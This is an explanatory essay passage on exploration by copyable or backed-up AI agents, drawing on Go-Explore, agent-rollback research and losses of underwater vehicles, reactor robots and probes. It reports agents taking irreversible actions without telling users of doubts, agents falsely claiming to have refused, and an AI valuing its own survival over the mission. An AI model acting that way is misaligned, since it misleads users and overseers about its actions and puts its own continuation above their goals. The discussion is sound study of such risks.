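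A follow-up, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), tested this on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. As the number of agents with seeds grew, the group learned much faster, and large groups did well after only 20 seconds. Groups that used the other methods gained little or nothing from extra members. *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) proves that, for a related method that injects randomness, each agent's shortfall from ideal performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so four times as many agents halve the shortfall.

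Another approach trains the agents to specialise. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents* (2025) that identical agents collect data faster than a single agent but don't cover more ground. If each agent keeps to its own region, the group covers more of the environment with fewer observations. In a survey of sea caves, ten instances would each get good at one type of cave.

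Language models also tend to bunch together. *ExComm* (2026) warns that agents with identical prompts may converge on the same line of reasoning, especially when they share information. Its remedy is a module that reads every agent's plan, looks for overlaps and neglected directions, and sends particular agents instructions on how to change course. The agents see these instructions but not one another's plans.

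Sharing information is still useful. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that learn to control robots by trying things out and writing programs based on what works. Four cooperating agents scored 92.2 after 4.9 hours, while a single agent scored 63.3 after 13.7 hours. The four had up to 19.6 hours of practice between them, so some of their lead may come from extra practice rather than cooperation. But if one explorer finds that a passage is deadly and can tell the others, the group loses only one vehicle there.

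Seeds and specialised routes send the copies to different places, which protects them from a danger in one place but not from an error of judgement they all share. If all ten misread soft mud as firm ground, they can all get stuck even on different routes. Reducing that risk takes explorers that judge the sea floor differently. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that different instructions won't achieve this and that different models will only partly achieve it.

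Whether an AI would welcome a colleague with different software depends on what it wants. If it only wants the trench mapped, it should welcome one, since the colleague might succeed where the copies all fail. But an AI that wants to survive, and counts only its own copies as itself, has a reason to prefer identical copies even though they are more likely to fail together, because it wouldn't count the colleague's survival as its own.

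## Exploring from saved states, and what cannot be restored

Game-playing AIs give the clearest evidence of how restoring changes the way an AI explores. Sending ten explorers into a trench takes ten vehicles, but a program can save a whole computer game and load it again, so one explorer can die thousands of times for little more than the cost of the computing.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Pitfall is harder, with only 32 rewards across 255 rooms and many moves that lose a few points. AIs that learned Pitfall by trial and error found the penalties before the rewards and ended up standing still or pacing near the start. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) expect a similar problem with a robot that has to find survivors in a disaster area while limiting damage to itself. At first, the robot is much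 more likely to be damaged than to find anybody, so it may learn not to explore.

Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that two other problems were holding AIs back. They call the first detachment. Many agents earned a bonus for visiting new places. Such an agent might get halfway through one maze, wander by chance into a second and explore all of that. Nothing then drew it back to the unexplored half of the first maze, because it had already used up the bonuses on the way there.

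Derailment happens when an agent fails to get back to a place it does remember. Most agents explored by mixing random moves into everything they did, including the journey back. If a room is 200 moves away and one wrong move ruins the attempt, an agent that gets 1% of its moves wrong arrives only 13% of the time.

### Going back before going on

Go-Explore deals with both problems by separating the return from the exploring. It repeats five steps:

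1. Keep an archive of places reached so far. The 2019 version shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels and treats screens that then look alike as one place.
2. Choose a place from the archive, favouring those that it has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new.
3. Return there by loading the saved game, without exploring on the way.
4. Take up to 100 random actions from there.
5. Add any new place to the archive, with a saved game and the moves that led to it. If the explorer reached a known place with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer moves, replace the old entry.

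If the character dies during the fourth step, the program ignores the fatal move, keeps every place it found before that, and loads another save. It loses at most the rest of those 100 actions, so it has almost no reason to avoid dangerous rooms.

The result is a list of moves that works only if the game unfolds the same way every time. A final stage therefore trains a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions, that can play without loading saves. The policy starts near the end of a successful run and practises until it does at least as well as the run did from there. The starting point then moves back a little, and the process repeats until the policy starts from the beginning. During this stage the game starts after a random delay and sometimes repeats the previous action, so memorised moves no longer work.

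In *First return, then explore* (2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues improved the method and added a variant that never loads a save. This variant learns a policy for playing its way back to places in the archive. The table gives average scores from 2021. "Extra information" means the program sorted places by the character's room and position (and, in Montezuma's Revenge, by level and keys) instead of by the shrunken screen.

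| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, loading saves | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, loading saves, extra information | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, playing its way back, extra information | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The highest score on Montezuma's Revenge was above the human record of 1.2 million. In 2019, the version with extra information had averaged 666,474 on that game and 59,494 on Pitfall, while the version without it found no rewards on Pitfall.

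With the same extra information, the variant that loaded saves scored about 18 times as high on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as high on Pitfall as the variant that didn't. These ratios overstate the value of the saves, since the two variants also explored and trained differently, and the one without saves was still improving when its training stopped. The variant without saves still beat the earlier algorithms by a wide margin, so much of the benefit came from remembering promising places and returning to them before exploring further, which an explorer in the real world can also do.

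An explorer that loads saves can also learn a bad route. Ecoffet and colleagues call this the busy-highway problem. An agent has to cross a road, either on foot through traffic or by a longer route over a bridge. Suppose nine out of ten attempts on foot end in death. An explorer with 50 attempts has a 99.5% chance of crossing on foot at least once, and the archive will then keep that route instead of the bridge because it is shorter. An agent that follows it without a save to load will probably die. Explorers that have to return to the far side without loading a save should avoid this mistake, because they can't rely on surviving the road a second time.

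### Agents that rewind their own work

Later systems replaced the random choices with a language model's judgement. In *Intelligent Go-Explore*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 choose which saved state to return to, what to try there and which discoveries to keep. The system solved each of 100 hard arithmetic puzzles within 150 operations. It also lists the actions already tried from each state, so the model can avoid repeating them.

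Agents that write software or manage files now use the same idea to recover from mistakes. *Planarian* (2026) points out that an agent that tries several plans needs a way to stop the side effects of an abandoned plan from interfering with the next one. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that records the agent's files and context at every step. The context is the text of instructions, actions and results that the model works from. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier step and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context to that step and adds the note.

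In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It made the repair, but then ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote the test files. An agent that carried on from there could not recreate the files exactly. Another went back to the beginning each time, which erased the finished repair, and it still hadn't succeeded after 26 restarts. The agent that could choose where to return went back to just before the mistake and finished the job.

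Zhuang and colleagues also switched off parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks. The table also includes a row for a lost explorer whose crew restarts it from the morning's backup.

| After a failure | World restored | Agent's memory restored | Note about the failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.8% |
| Old memory kept | Yes | No | Yes | 65.9% |
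| No rewinding | No | No | Not needed | 62.2% |
| No note | Yes | Yes | No | 51.2% |
| World left as it was | No | Yes | Yes | 43.9% |
| Lost explorer, restored from backup | No | Yes | No | Not tested |

Restoring the agent but not the world was worse than restoring nothing. The agent was restored to its state from before the damage, but the damage remained, and a note about the failure didn't make up for this. An explorer restored from a backup is in a similar position, but without the note. The analogy is loose, since these agents were editing files and could always try again. The results also come from one model, and in the main comparison, three runs of the same task ended differently about a quarter of the time.

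Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, found a similar pattern on simulated science experiments. Their system, which restores earlier states and keeps the lessons from abandoned attempts, completed 76.8% of the tasks. It completed 69.4% without the lessons and 70.5% without the restoring, while a standard agent with neither completed 67.9%. They warn that a lesson can be wrong for the restored world. For example, an agent that unlocked a door and then went back may remember the door as open when it is locked again. A restored explorer can make the opposite mistake, because it may remember a tunnel that was open in the morning but that its own wreck has since blocked.

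### What a backup leaves as it was

Loading a saved state in a simulator restores both the explorer and the world, whereas a backup restores only the explorer. The owners therefore need another vehicle to try again, and the new attempt starts from the surface, not from the deepest point the last explorer reached. Loading the saved game is the only one of Go-Explore's five steps with no physical counterpart.

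Go-Explore keeps its archive outside the game, so loading a save undoes a death without erasing what the program has found. When a real vehicle is lost while exploring, its discoveries are lost with it, except for whatever it had already sent home. The crew may know that the vehicle is lost but have no map of the area it explored.

Suppose four passages lead out of a cavern, three of them are fatal, and all four look alike. The crew sends one vehicle at a time and restores the same backup after each loss. If the AI chooses at random and never learns what happened to its predecessors, the crew will lose three vehicles on average before one gets through. If each explorer sends a short message saying which passage it is entering, the crew can tell the next one which passages to avoid, and the average loss falls to 1.5 vehicles.

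An AI that doesn't choose at random can do much worse, because given the same memories and the same view of the cavern, it may pick the same passage every time. There is a three-in-four chance that this passage is fatal, and if it is, the AI will keep losing vehicles until somebody steps in. Even without a message, a crew that suspects this can tell the restored AI that it has died there before and should distrust its first choice.

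The original Go-Explore can repeat a fatal move too, because it doesn't record which moves were fatal. This is a serious problem if each death destroys a vehicle, but hardly matters if it only wastes a few seconds of computing.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three conditions for undoing a software agent's action exactly: the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A wrecked vehicle fails the first two, since nobody can record a hull and write it back. They also found that restoring a whole file to its earlier state wiped out the changes a colleague had made since. A crew would make the same mistake if it loaded the morning's backup into a vehicle that had been out of contact but was still working, erasing everything the explorer had learned that day.

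### Places with no way back

Imagine a crawler on an undersea ledge, A. A gentle ramp leads to a second ledge, B, and the crawler can drive the ramp in both directions. From B, a steep slope of loose gravel leads down to a basin, C. The crawler can slide down, but its tracks can't grip the gravel well enough to climb back up.

In a simulator, an explorer can visit C, then load a save and return to A. The real crawler can visit C only once. If its AI has a backup, the crew can restart the AI on the ship, but the crawler stays in the basin, where it may still be useful if it can send data home.

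Researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for ways to explore without getting trapped like this. One is to make a move only if the explorer is likely enough to get back. With a threshold of 95%, the crawler would drive to B but refuse to go to C, whatever was down there, so it could miss the best discovery in the area. The rule also protects the crawler less than it seems to. If the crawler has a 95% chance of returning from each trip, it has only a 36% chance of returning from all of 20 trips.

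The explorer also needs to estimate its chance of return. In ordinary robot learning, a person carries the robot back to the start after each attempt. To reduce this work, a robot can learn both the task and how to get back to the start. If it looks unlikely to be able to return from the place ahead, it turns back before it gets there. Waghmare and Sufi cite learned reset policies of this kind as a way to keep agents out of states they can't reliably leave. But the robot has to learn to recognise traps, and unless it can practise in a simulator, it may learn by getting stuck in some. Somebody then has to rescue it, which may be impossible in a place such as the water under an ice shelf, though it is easy in a laboratory.

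A backup changes what counts as "getting back." The owners of a cheap crawler may count the AI as back from C once they restart it from the backup, and drop the rule, but the owners of a unique crawler should keep the rule.

Losing the crawler may not be the only permanent effect. If it gets stuck in a tunnel that leads to three of the area's ten caves, later explorers can't reach those three. Waghmare and Sufi also mention relative-reachability penalties, which measure this kind of harm. In the simplest version, the crawler would lose 0.3 points for cutting off three caves in ten. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the AI survives, so a backup leaves it unchanged.

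*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions of software agents by what it takes to reverse them. Some change nothing, some can be undone exactly, some can only be compensated for at a loss, and some are permanent. For the crawler, taking a photograph changes nothing, driving along the ramp can be undone, dropping ballast is a loss that the crew can make good, and bringing down the tunnel roof is permanent. *Revisable by Design* argues that better planning can't reduce the loss from actions that can't be undone exactly, though better tools can. A cable and winch at B would turn the gravel slope into an ordinary return trip, which at some sites may be more useful than more frequent backups.

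### Whether habits from resettable practice last

AI agents often practise in environments that can be reset. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system for training language-model agents in a sealed environment. The system keeps the agents from changing anything outside that environment and restores it from a checkpoint after a failure. *Learning to Explore* (2026) teaches agents to undo their own moves, so that they treat exploration as reversible rather than as "a terminal risk". Such an agent might drive down the gravel slope expecting to drive back up.

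Frequent resets don't necessarily make an agent careless, however. An agent learns to avoid dying if death ends the game and it loses every reward it could still have earned, no matter how often the operators start a new game. In the exploring stage of Go-Explore, the program doesn't lose those rewards, because it loads a save and carries on. The policies in the final stage do lose them when they die, and they went on to score well without saves. So carelessness probably depends more on whether the agent loses anything by making a mistake during training than on whether the operators can reset the world.

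Resettable practice could even be a good way to teach caution. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using Go-Explore to search a simulator for as many different disasters as possible, then training robots on those disasters before they operate in the real world.

The direct test would be to train the same agent with and without easy resets, then compare the two where losses are permanent. The available evidence is less direct. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents requests such as cancelling a named person's flight when two reservations matched the name. For 13 older models, they compared a permanent action with one the agent could undo using a restore tool. Models that had held back from the permanent action acted more often when they could undo it. On requests that named one record clearly and another ambiguously, four of them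 acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often.

So at least some models take more chances when they learn that a mistake is reversible, as a sensible explorer would. Telling the user about the other reservation while the mistake could still be undone would have made this safe, but they seldom did so. Twelve models acted after a search reported two matches but showed only one, and 11 of them mentioned the doubt in at most half of those runs. An explorer with the same habit would take the extra risk that its backup allows without reporting which passage it had entered.

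Other tests show agents being careless when they cannot undo their actions. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that models recognised over 98% of risks in the abstract, but when doing tasks, they avoided those risks in only 4.8% to 25.6% of tests. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. Neither result shows that resettable training is the cause.

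Newer models are more careful, at least when they can see a reason to be. When the search reported a second reservation without showing it, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra looked it up every time and never cancelled. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user that it hadn't cancelled anything because "cancelling can't be undone". When nothing hinted at a second reservation, the same three models cancelled in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a fault in the search tool, since the models had no way to know about the second reservation. An explorer in an unmapped trench is often in the same position, because nothing marks the gravel slope as dangerous.

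### A conjecture about agents that can start again

Brunet (2026) makes a more general conjecture in *Identity from the Outside*. If an agent's operators can undo whatever happens to it, and it can act on that knowledge, it will in the long run behave differently from an agent that has to live with the consequences. Brunet called this a theorem in an earlier version of the argument but has withdrawn that description. The paper is about AI copies of people's personalities, and whether somebody who knew the person well would eventually notice the difference.

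The conjecture has four conditions. The agent must have beliefs about whether its operators can save, reset or copy it, and those beliefs must affect what it does. Events must have lasting effects on resources, goals or commitments that the agent takes into account. The people judging the agent must have a long time to look for signs such as caution and reluctance to break promises. And an agent with nothing at stake must not be able to fake those signs easily.

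The conjecture would predict that an exploring AI with a good backup gradually stops behaving as if losses were real. But a backup cancels only some of the consequences of a loss, and an explorer that wants the trench mapped still has reason to be careful with its vehicle and samples. The conjecture is more worrying for an explorer that cares only about its own survival and thinks the backup guarantees it.

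The last of the four conditions looks doubtful too. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a mistake would not have lost a real traveller a flight or had consequences for the models, yet the newest models still stopped to ask. Training seems able to produce careful behaviour without real stakes, at least in short tasks. Brunet's conjecture is about whether such behaviour would last through a two-year expedition, which short tests can't settle.

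Brunet has proposed, but not run, an experiment in which some agents believe that their operators can reset them and others do not. In each group, the operators would secretly undo the consequences for half of the agents. Brunet predicts that an agent's caution will depend on what it believes and what it has lost so far, and that the operators' hidden ability to reset it will make no difference. If this holds for explorers, an AI whose backup fails while it is out of contact will keep taking the risks that the backup had justified.

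## Robots under ice, in the deep sea and in damaged reactors

Oceanographers often send uncrewed vehicles into places from which some will not return. The people who plan the routes and understand the equipment stay on the ship, so in an accident they lose a vehicle and perhaps its data, but no skills or memories. Owners whose AI has a perfect backup are in much the same position, so the risks oceanographers have accepted are a fair guide to how bold those owners would be.

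The best-documented case is Autosub3, a self-steering vehicle 6.7 metres long that the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton sent under an Antarctic glacier in 2009. Its owner set a maximum acceptable probability of loss, and engineers had to get their estimate below it before the vehicle could go.

### The limit for Autosub3

The centre had already lost one vehicle this way. Autosub2 disappeared on 16 February 2005 under 250 metres of ice, about 15 km in from the edge of the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf (the floating end of a glacier). Nobody could reach the wreck. A board of inquiry blamed a technical failure, most likely a fault introduced during manufacture or assembly. It thought a loss of power and an abort command were equally likely. An abort command makes the vehicle rise so that a ship can collect it at the surface, but under an ice shelf the ice stops it from surfacing.

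The inquiry recommended that the centre estimate the risk before any further campaign. Brito and Griffiths describe the procedure that followed in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*. The owner, here the centre's director, sets the highest acceptable probability of loss, based on the costs of buying, running and replacing the vehicle. The chief scientist lists the trips the science needs, and the engineers estimate the chance of losing the vehicle on them. If the estimate is above the limit, they have to reduce the danger or drop some trips.

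Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey wanted to find out how warm water gets under Pine Island Glacier and melts it. He drew up a minimum plan and a fuller one, each in two versions, because sea ice might block the way to the glacier.

| Plan | Trips under the ice shelf | Sea ice in the way | Director's limit | First estimate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three of 60 km | No | 10% | 26% to 56% |
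| 2 | Three of 60 km | Yes | 17% | 40% to 81% |
| 3 | Three of 60 km, three of 120 km | No | 20% | 53% to 86% |
| 4 | Three of 60 km, three of 120 km | Yes | 23% | 64% to 96% |

The director's four limits range from three to seven times the crew-loss threshold for the first Artemis landings. No lives were at risk, but the centre had only one Autosub3, and all four limits are far below the 60% that made sense for a backed-up AI in a cheap body.

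The limit must depend on more than financial considerations, since it changed between plans even though the vehicle cost the same under each. But Griffiths and Trembanis, in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, say that the procedure derives the limit purely from such considerations, among which they include the owner's appetite for risk. By the formula for a single trip, leaving out running costs, a limit of 10% means that the owner values the science at a ninth of what the loss would cost, and a limit of 20% means a quarter. So the director acted as if the fuller plan were worth a little over twice as much as the minimum one.

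Plan 2 is harder to explain this way. It has the same trips under the ice shelf as plan 1, but with sea ice in front of the shelf, and the director accepted a 17% risk for it instead of 10%. Measurements under the sea ice may have had some value of their own. The director may also have raised the limit because the route was more dangerous and a 10% limit would have ruled it out, much as NASA's limits followed what engineers could build.

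### Why the first 30 kilometres mattered

Too few vehicles had gone under ice shelves to estimate how often they were lost. But the centre had a log of every fault in Autosub3's trials, which averaged roughly one every 32 km. At that rate, a 120 km trip would have about four faults. Most faults are harmless, so the centre had to work out how many would cause the loss of the vehicle under ice.

In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) report that eight specialists estimated, for each of 63 of these faults, the probability that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in a particular environment. Each specialist's average across all the faults fell between 7% and 39% for operations under an ice shelf, and between 0.2% and 7% for open water.

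Brito and Griffiths sorted the specialists into optimists and pessimists and calculated the risk separately for each group, which is why the first estimates are ranges. For ice shelves, only two of the eight counted as optimists, so the lower end of each range depends heavily on their two judgments.

To get from single faults to the chance of coming home, they adapted the Kaplan-Meier curve, which medical researchers use to show what share of patients are still alive after a given time. The medical curve drops a step at each death. Autosub3 had never been lost, so each fault counted as a fraction of a loss instead. The chance of surviving to a distance r is

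S(r) = (1 − P₁/n₁) × (1 − P₂/n₂) × …

with one term for each fault that happened before r. Here P is the judged probability that the fault would have been fatal, and n is the number of entries in the record that reach at least that far. Suppose 40 entries reach 10 km, and a fault there would be fatal half the time. The curve then drops by 1.25% at 10 km.

The optimists' curve for ice shelves falls by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and by only 2 over the next 70. A bad connector or a wrong setting usually becomes apparent soon after launch. Each trip starts again at the top of the curve, so three trips face the 10% risk three times. These early risks alone combine to 27%, close to the 26% in the table.

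This suggested a simple remedy, which was to run the vehicle's first stretch in open water while the crew monitored it from the ship, so that most faults would happen where they could recover it. A vehicle that had survived 30 km had about a 98% chance of surviving the next 70 km. The engineers also redesigned an actuator (the motor that moves a steering surface) that had flooded during a trial and left the stern plane stuck, and they deleted that trial's faults from the record. With both changes, the estimate met the director's limit if the crew monitored the first 28 km under plan 1, 33 km under plan 2, 43 km under plan 3 and 48 km under plan 4.

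Deleting a fault from the record assumes that the repair works and causes no new faults. In an earlier trial, a newly designed rudder actuator overheated on its first use, making the vehicle go in circles for most of the mission. The calculation also assumed that ten short future missions would pass without a fault. But faults occurred in the last trials before Antarctica, in June 2008, and the centre's own experts thought one of them would have had a two-in-three chance of causing the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf.

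### A collision and a ridge

The ship reached Pine Island Bay in January 2009 and found, unusually, no sea ice. The team decided to carry out plan 1 and then the rest of plan 3. After a test dive, Autosub3 made three trips, each 30 km under the glacier and 30 km back out, and returned with good data every time.

On its next trip the robot was meant to go 60 km under the ice, but at 55 km its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice. The impact damaged its nose and some of its instruments, but it found its own way to the meeting point in open water. It brought back evidence of a ridge about 300 metres high across a seabed that the planners had thought was fairly flat. Such a ridge affects how warm water reaches the ice, and Jenkins asked for two more trips to map it.

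So the science became more valuable just as the danger began to look worse. The damage was easy to repair, but three of the centre's own experts judged that a collision of this kind would lose the vehicle 58% of the time. They added it to the record as 0.58 of a loss and fitted a smooth curve to the result:

S(x) = e^(−(x/3,055)^0.5716)

Here x is the distance in kilometres. Because the exponent is below 1, each further kilometre is a little safer than the one before. Brito and Griffiths report that each of the two trips, with 100 km under ice and 48 km of monitoring, carried a risk of about 5%, and that the pair carried a risk of 9%. The director approved both trips, and both succeeded. Autosub3 covered 510 km under the ice shelf during the campaign.

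The 9% looks a little low, because the curve gives that figure only if the 48 monitored kilometres count towards the 100. If the vehicle first runs 48 km in open water and then 100 km under the ice, the curve gives about 8% for each trip and 15% for both together. That is still below the 20% the director had accepted for all of plan 3, so the decision might well have been the same.

Critics had objected to earlier risk estimates because they came from Griffiths, who was close to the Autosub team, and the centre brought in outside specialists partly to answer them. After the collision, the three people who reassessed the risk all came from the centre, and Griffiths was one of them. It is hard to convene an independent panel from a ship off Antarctica, but people who have just found a 300-metre ridge are likely to be less detached than outsiders about whether to go back.

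People did all of this weighing. Autosub3 could more or less avoid obstacles, and it could turn back when the gap between seabed and ice got too narrow. But it didn't value its own survival or weigh exploring the ridge against the price of a new vehicle.

### Losses in trenches and under glaciers

When Autosub2 was lost, any data from its last trip and the evidence of what went wrong were lost with it. Its replacement, Autosub3, was already making trial dives in July 2005, five months after the accident. Most of the delay came afterwards, in the three and a half years of trials and repairs before the centre sent it under Antarctic ice.

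The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution lost Nereus, a robot it had built to reach the deepest parts of the ocean, in May 2014 at a depth of about 9,900 metres in the Kermadec Trench, north-east of New Zealand. According to a log in slides from UNOLS, which coordinates US universities' research ships, the crew called the vehicle constantly from 13:02 GMT, sent it abort codes and moved the ship about to try to regain contact. At 01:46 the next morning somebody on the bridge saw debris, and a small boat recovered pieces of Nereus.

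The vehicle had probably imploded. The crew still had the pictures it had sent up a hair-thin optical fibre, but anything it had collected on that dive was gone. Woods Hole built no direct replacement. It later worked with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on Orpheus, a much smaller and cheaper vehicle for the same depths. Building cheaper vehicles is one way to respond when a unique one proves too valuable to lose.

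Ran, the University of Gothenburg's underwater vehicle, was one of three of its kind in the world when it first launched. According to SciTechDaily, it spent 27 days surveying the underside of the Dotson Ice Shelf, travelling over 1,000 km and reaching as far as 17 km under the ice. It found ridges, valleys and plateaus where researchers had expected smooth ice. It disappeared in January 2024, after completing one dive on the return expedition. By then it had completed more than 40 successful missions over six years.

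The earlier maps were safe because Ran had brought them home. But the team lost the chance to survey the same ice again and see how it had changed, and no later vehicle can measure the ice as it was in 2024. Insurance and the donation both helped pay for the successor, Ran II, which is due this winter and will then need trials. If these take as long as Autosub3's did, Gothenburg's gap will be closer to seven years than three.

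Anna Wåhlin, the oceanographer who led the work, said of Ran's loss, "I think this is a better end than it gathering dust in a garage." That is a reasonable thing to say about Ran, but it is hard to imagine anyone saying it about a human diver, and it would be uncomfortable to say about an AI that minded being lost.

Owners of cheaper vehicles have accepted much heavier losses. Griffiths and Trembanis record that eight of the first ten Seagliders were lost during development and early use, along with two of the next twelve. A Seaglider is a small vehicle that drifts up and down through the ocean for months and sends its data by satellite whenever it surfaces. It costs a fraction of what an Autosub does, and if one disappears, its owners lose only the measurements it made since it last surfaced.

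### Titan

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. Physically, the loss was much like that of Nereus. Ships and aircraft from several countries searched for four days, until a remotely operated vehicle found the debris on the seabed.

OceanGate built Titan's hull from carbon fibre, an unusual material for a crewed vehicle at that depth, and didn't have it certified by an independent body. As Titan came up from a dive in July 2022, the people aboard heard a loud bang, and the company's sensors recorded that the hull behaved differently afterwards. The US Coast Guard's investigation, published in 2025, concluded that the deaths were preventable and that OceanGate should have acted on those readings.

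The engineers in Southampton would have logged a bang like that and asked what fraction of a loss it represented, as they did for incidents on their uncrewed vehicle. OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, was piloting Titan when it imploded. He had risked his own life by deciding to dive, but that didn't make his estimate of the danger any better. Having a lot to lose is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't protect anyone if the decision-maker misjudges the probability of loss.

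### Inside the reactors at Fukushima

After the tsunami of March 2011, three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan melted down. The radiation around the melted fuel would give a person a fatal dose within minutes. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, has therefore relied on robots to look for the fuel, and several of them never came out.

Quince, a tracked robot from Japanese university laboratories, was lost on the third floor of the Unit 2 building in October 2011 when its communication cable failed. Its developers gave the next pair better cable handling and a radio link, so that one robot could help if the other's cable broke. In April 2015, a robot that could change its shape to fit through a narrow pipe got stuck inside the containment vessel of Unit 1 after about ten metres, and the operators cut its cable. They sent in a second one a few days later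 and left it inside too after it completed its survey.

In February 2017, the operators withdrew a cleaning robot from Unit 2 after about two hours because radiation was ruining its camera. A scorpion-shaped robot then went in but jammed on debris and stayed there.

The scorpion's designers had built it to withstand a total dose of about 1,000 sieverts, or ten hours at 100 sieverts an hour. Every hour in a reactor adds to the dose, so a robot that has been working for nine hours is more likely to fail than a new one, whereas under the ice, a vehicle like Autosub3 that had run for 30 km without trouble was less likely to fail than one just launched. A long trial run next to the fuel would only use up the robot's working life.

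Later designs avoided some of the obstacles and exposed less of the equipment to danger. In July 2017 a swimming robot about the size of a loaf of bread entered the flooded Unit 3, where it could pass over debris that would have stopped a tracked machine. It sent back pictures of what looked like melted fuel, and returned. For Unit 2, engineers built a long telescopic device that reaches in through a pipe and can be pulled out again. In November 2024 it brought out the first sample of melted fuel, weighing less than a gram.

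The operators of all these machines worked from safer places and remembered what went wrong. After the scorpion robot jammed, the people planning the next attempt knew where it was and what it had driven into, which an AI restored from a backup made that morning would not know.

### A mixed fleet in Greenland

GIANT, a five-year British-led project, spreads the danger of its fieldwork over many machines. It studies how Greenland's glaciers melt and how this affects the circulation of the Atlantic. The National Oceanography Centre (2026) announced the project's fleet of airborne drones, marine robots and sensors in July. *Robots in the Arctic* (European Geosciences Union, 2026), written by three participants, describes the first of two planned campaigns, which went to Sorgenfri Glacier in East Greenland. Blocks of ice fall from the glacier's front without warning, so nobody can safely work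 beside it.

Marine Technology News' *Sonardyne USBL Systems Set Sail on Glacier Climate Mission* (2026) lists three different underwater vehicles, a robot boat and aerial drones. Two of the underwater vehicles, a Gavia and an ecoSUB, were to map the glacier's face together. The team had first practised this in Scottish waters, where the two vehicles coordinated by underwater signals, according to SAMS, a Scottish marine institute. The third was Boaty McBoatface, a long-range descendant of the Autosubs. It had already returned from a trip beneath half a kilometre of Antarctic ice, described in *Boaty McBoatface returns from first mission under the ice* (2018).

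The campaign seems to have gone well. A French news article, *Groenland* (2026), reports 523 instrument deployments, 261 profiles of the water's temperature and saltiness, and about 30 successive maps of the glacier's front. Boaty dived for the first time under the mélange, the jumble of icebergs and broken ice in front of the glacier. A small remote-controlled boat and a tethered underwater robot fixed a sensor to the ice wall, where it measured melting from a few millimetres away for 19 hours. The article mentions no lost vehicles, but doesn't say whether they all came back.

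A mixed fleet is less exposed to shared failures than ten Autosubs would be. But a vehicle lost in 2026 might not be replaced in time for the second campaign, which is a reason to bring every machine home. People still faced some of the danger, as a small team camped on the glacier to install a radar and seismic sensors by hand.

### What a copyable pilot would save

If each of these machines had carried an AI pilot with a recent backup, the losses would have been nearly the same for most of them. A copy of Autosub2's control software surely existed on a computer in Southampton, but it didn't bring back the hull or the data, or explain what had gone wrong. In Autosub3's log, mechanical problems account for about 30% of the faults and human error for 10%. A better pilot might have prevented some of the human errors but could have done little about the mechanical problems.

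An AI pilot on the submersible Titan would have saved one of the five people who died. The other four were there to see the wreck or to help show it to the rest, so sending a robot in their place would have defeated the purpose of the trip.

An AI pilot that can be copied would help more by reducing the time owners spend on trials. Some of Autosub3's three and a half years of trials went on learning how to operate it. An AI restored from a backup could bring that knowledge to a new vehicle on the first day, if the two vehicles were similar enough. The crew would still have to find any bad connectors in the new hull.

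The main benefit of copies is that owners could put a much more capable mind in the vehicle without having more to lose. Ran spent over 24 hours at a time out of contact, and its successor will have better navigation and stronger onboard decision-making so that it can respond better in an emergency. If that decision-making took years to train, the university would have to add it to the cost of losing the vehicle and become more cautious, unless it kept a copy in Gothenburg.

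## Space probes and the limits of backing up at a distance

Ran was out of contact under the ice for about a day at a time, and its owners could copy everything it had recorded when it came back. Most space probes never come back. An AI aboard one could save its memories only by radio, and the link gets slower as the probe gets further away.

### Sending a memory home

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 2 megabits a second, roughly the rate a spacecraft at Mars can reach, sending a terabyte takes 4 million seconds, or about 46 days. If the probe fails once every 100 days on average, there is a 37% chance that it will be lost before it finishes its first full backup.

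NASA's Voyager 1, launched in 1977 and now the most distant spacecraft, has a far slower link. The Watchers' *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line* (2026) gives its speed as about 160 bits a second, so a terabyte would take around 1,600 years to send. Voyager's memory holds only about 69 kilobytes, which it could send home in an hour. A mind capable enough to be useful on a distant probe is likely to be much harder to back up than the simple computers flown so far.

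An AI can leave a full copy on Earth before launch and send back only the changes. At 2 megabits a second, the link carries 21.6 gigabytes a day. An AI that stores 5 gigabytes of new memories a day can send them in under six hours. If it stores 30 gigabytes a day, its backlog grows by 8.4 gigabytes a day and reaches about 3 terabytes after a year. The mission's pictures and measurements also need the link, so backups get less than the full 21.6 gigabytes.

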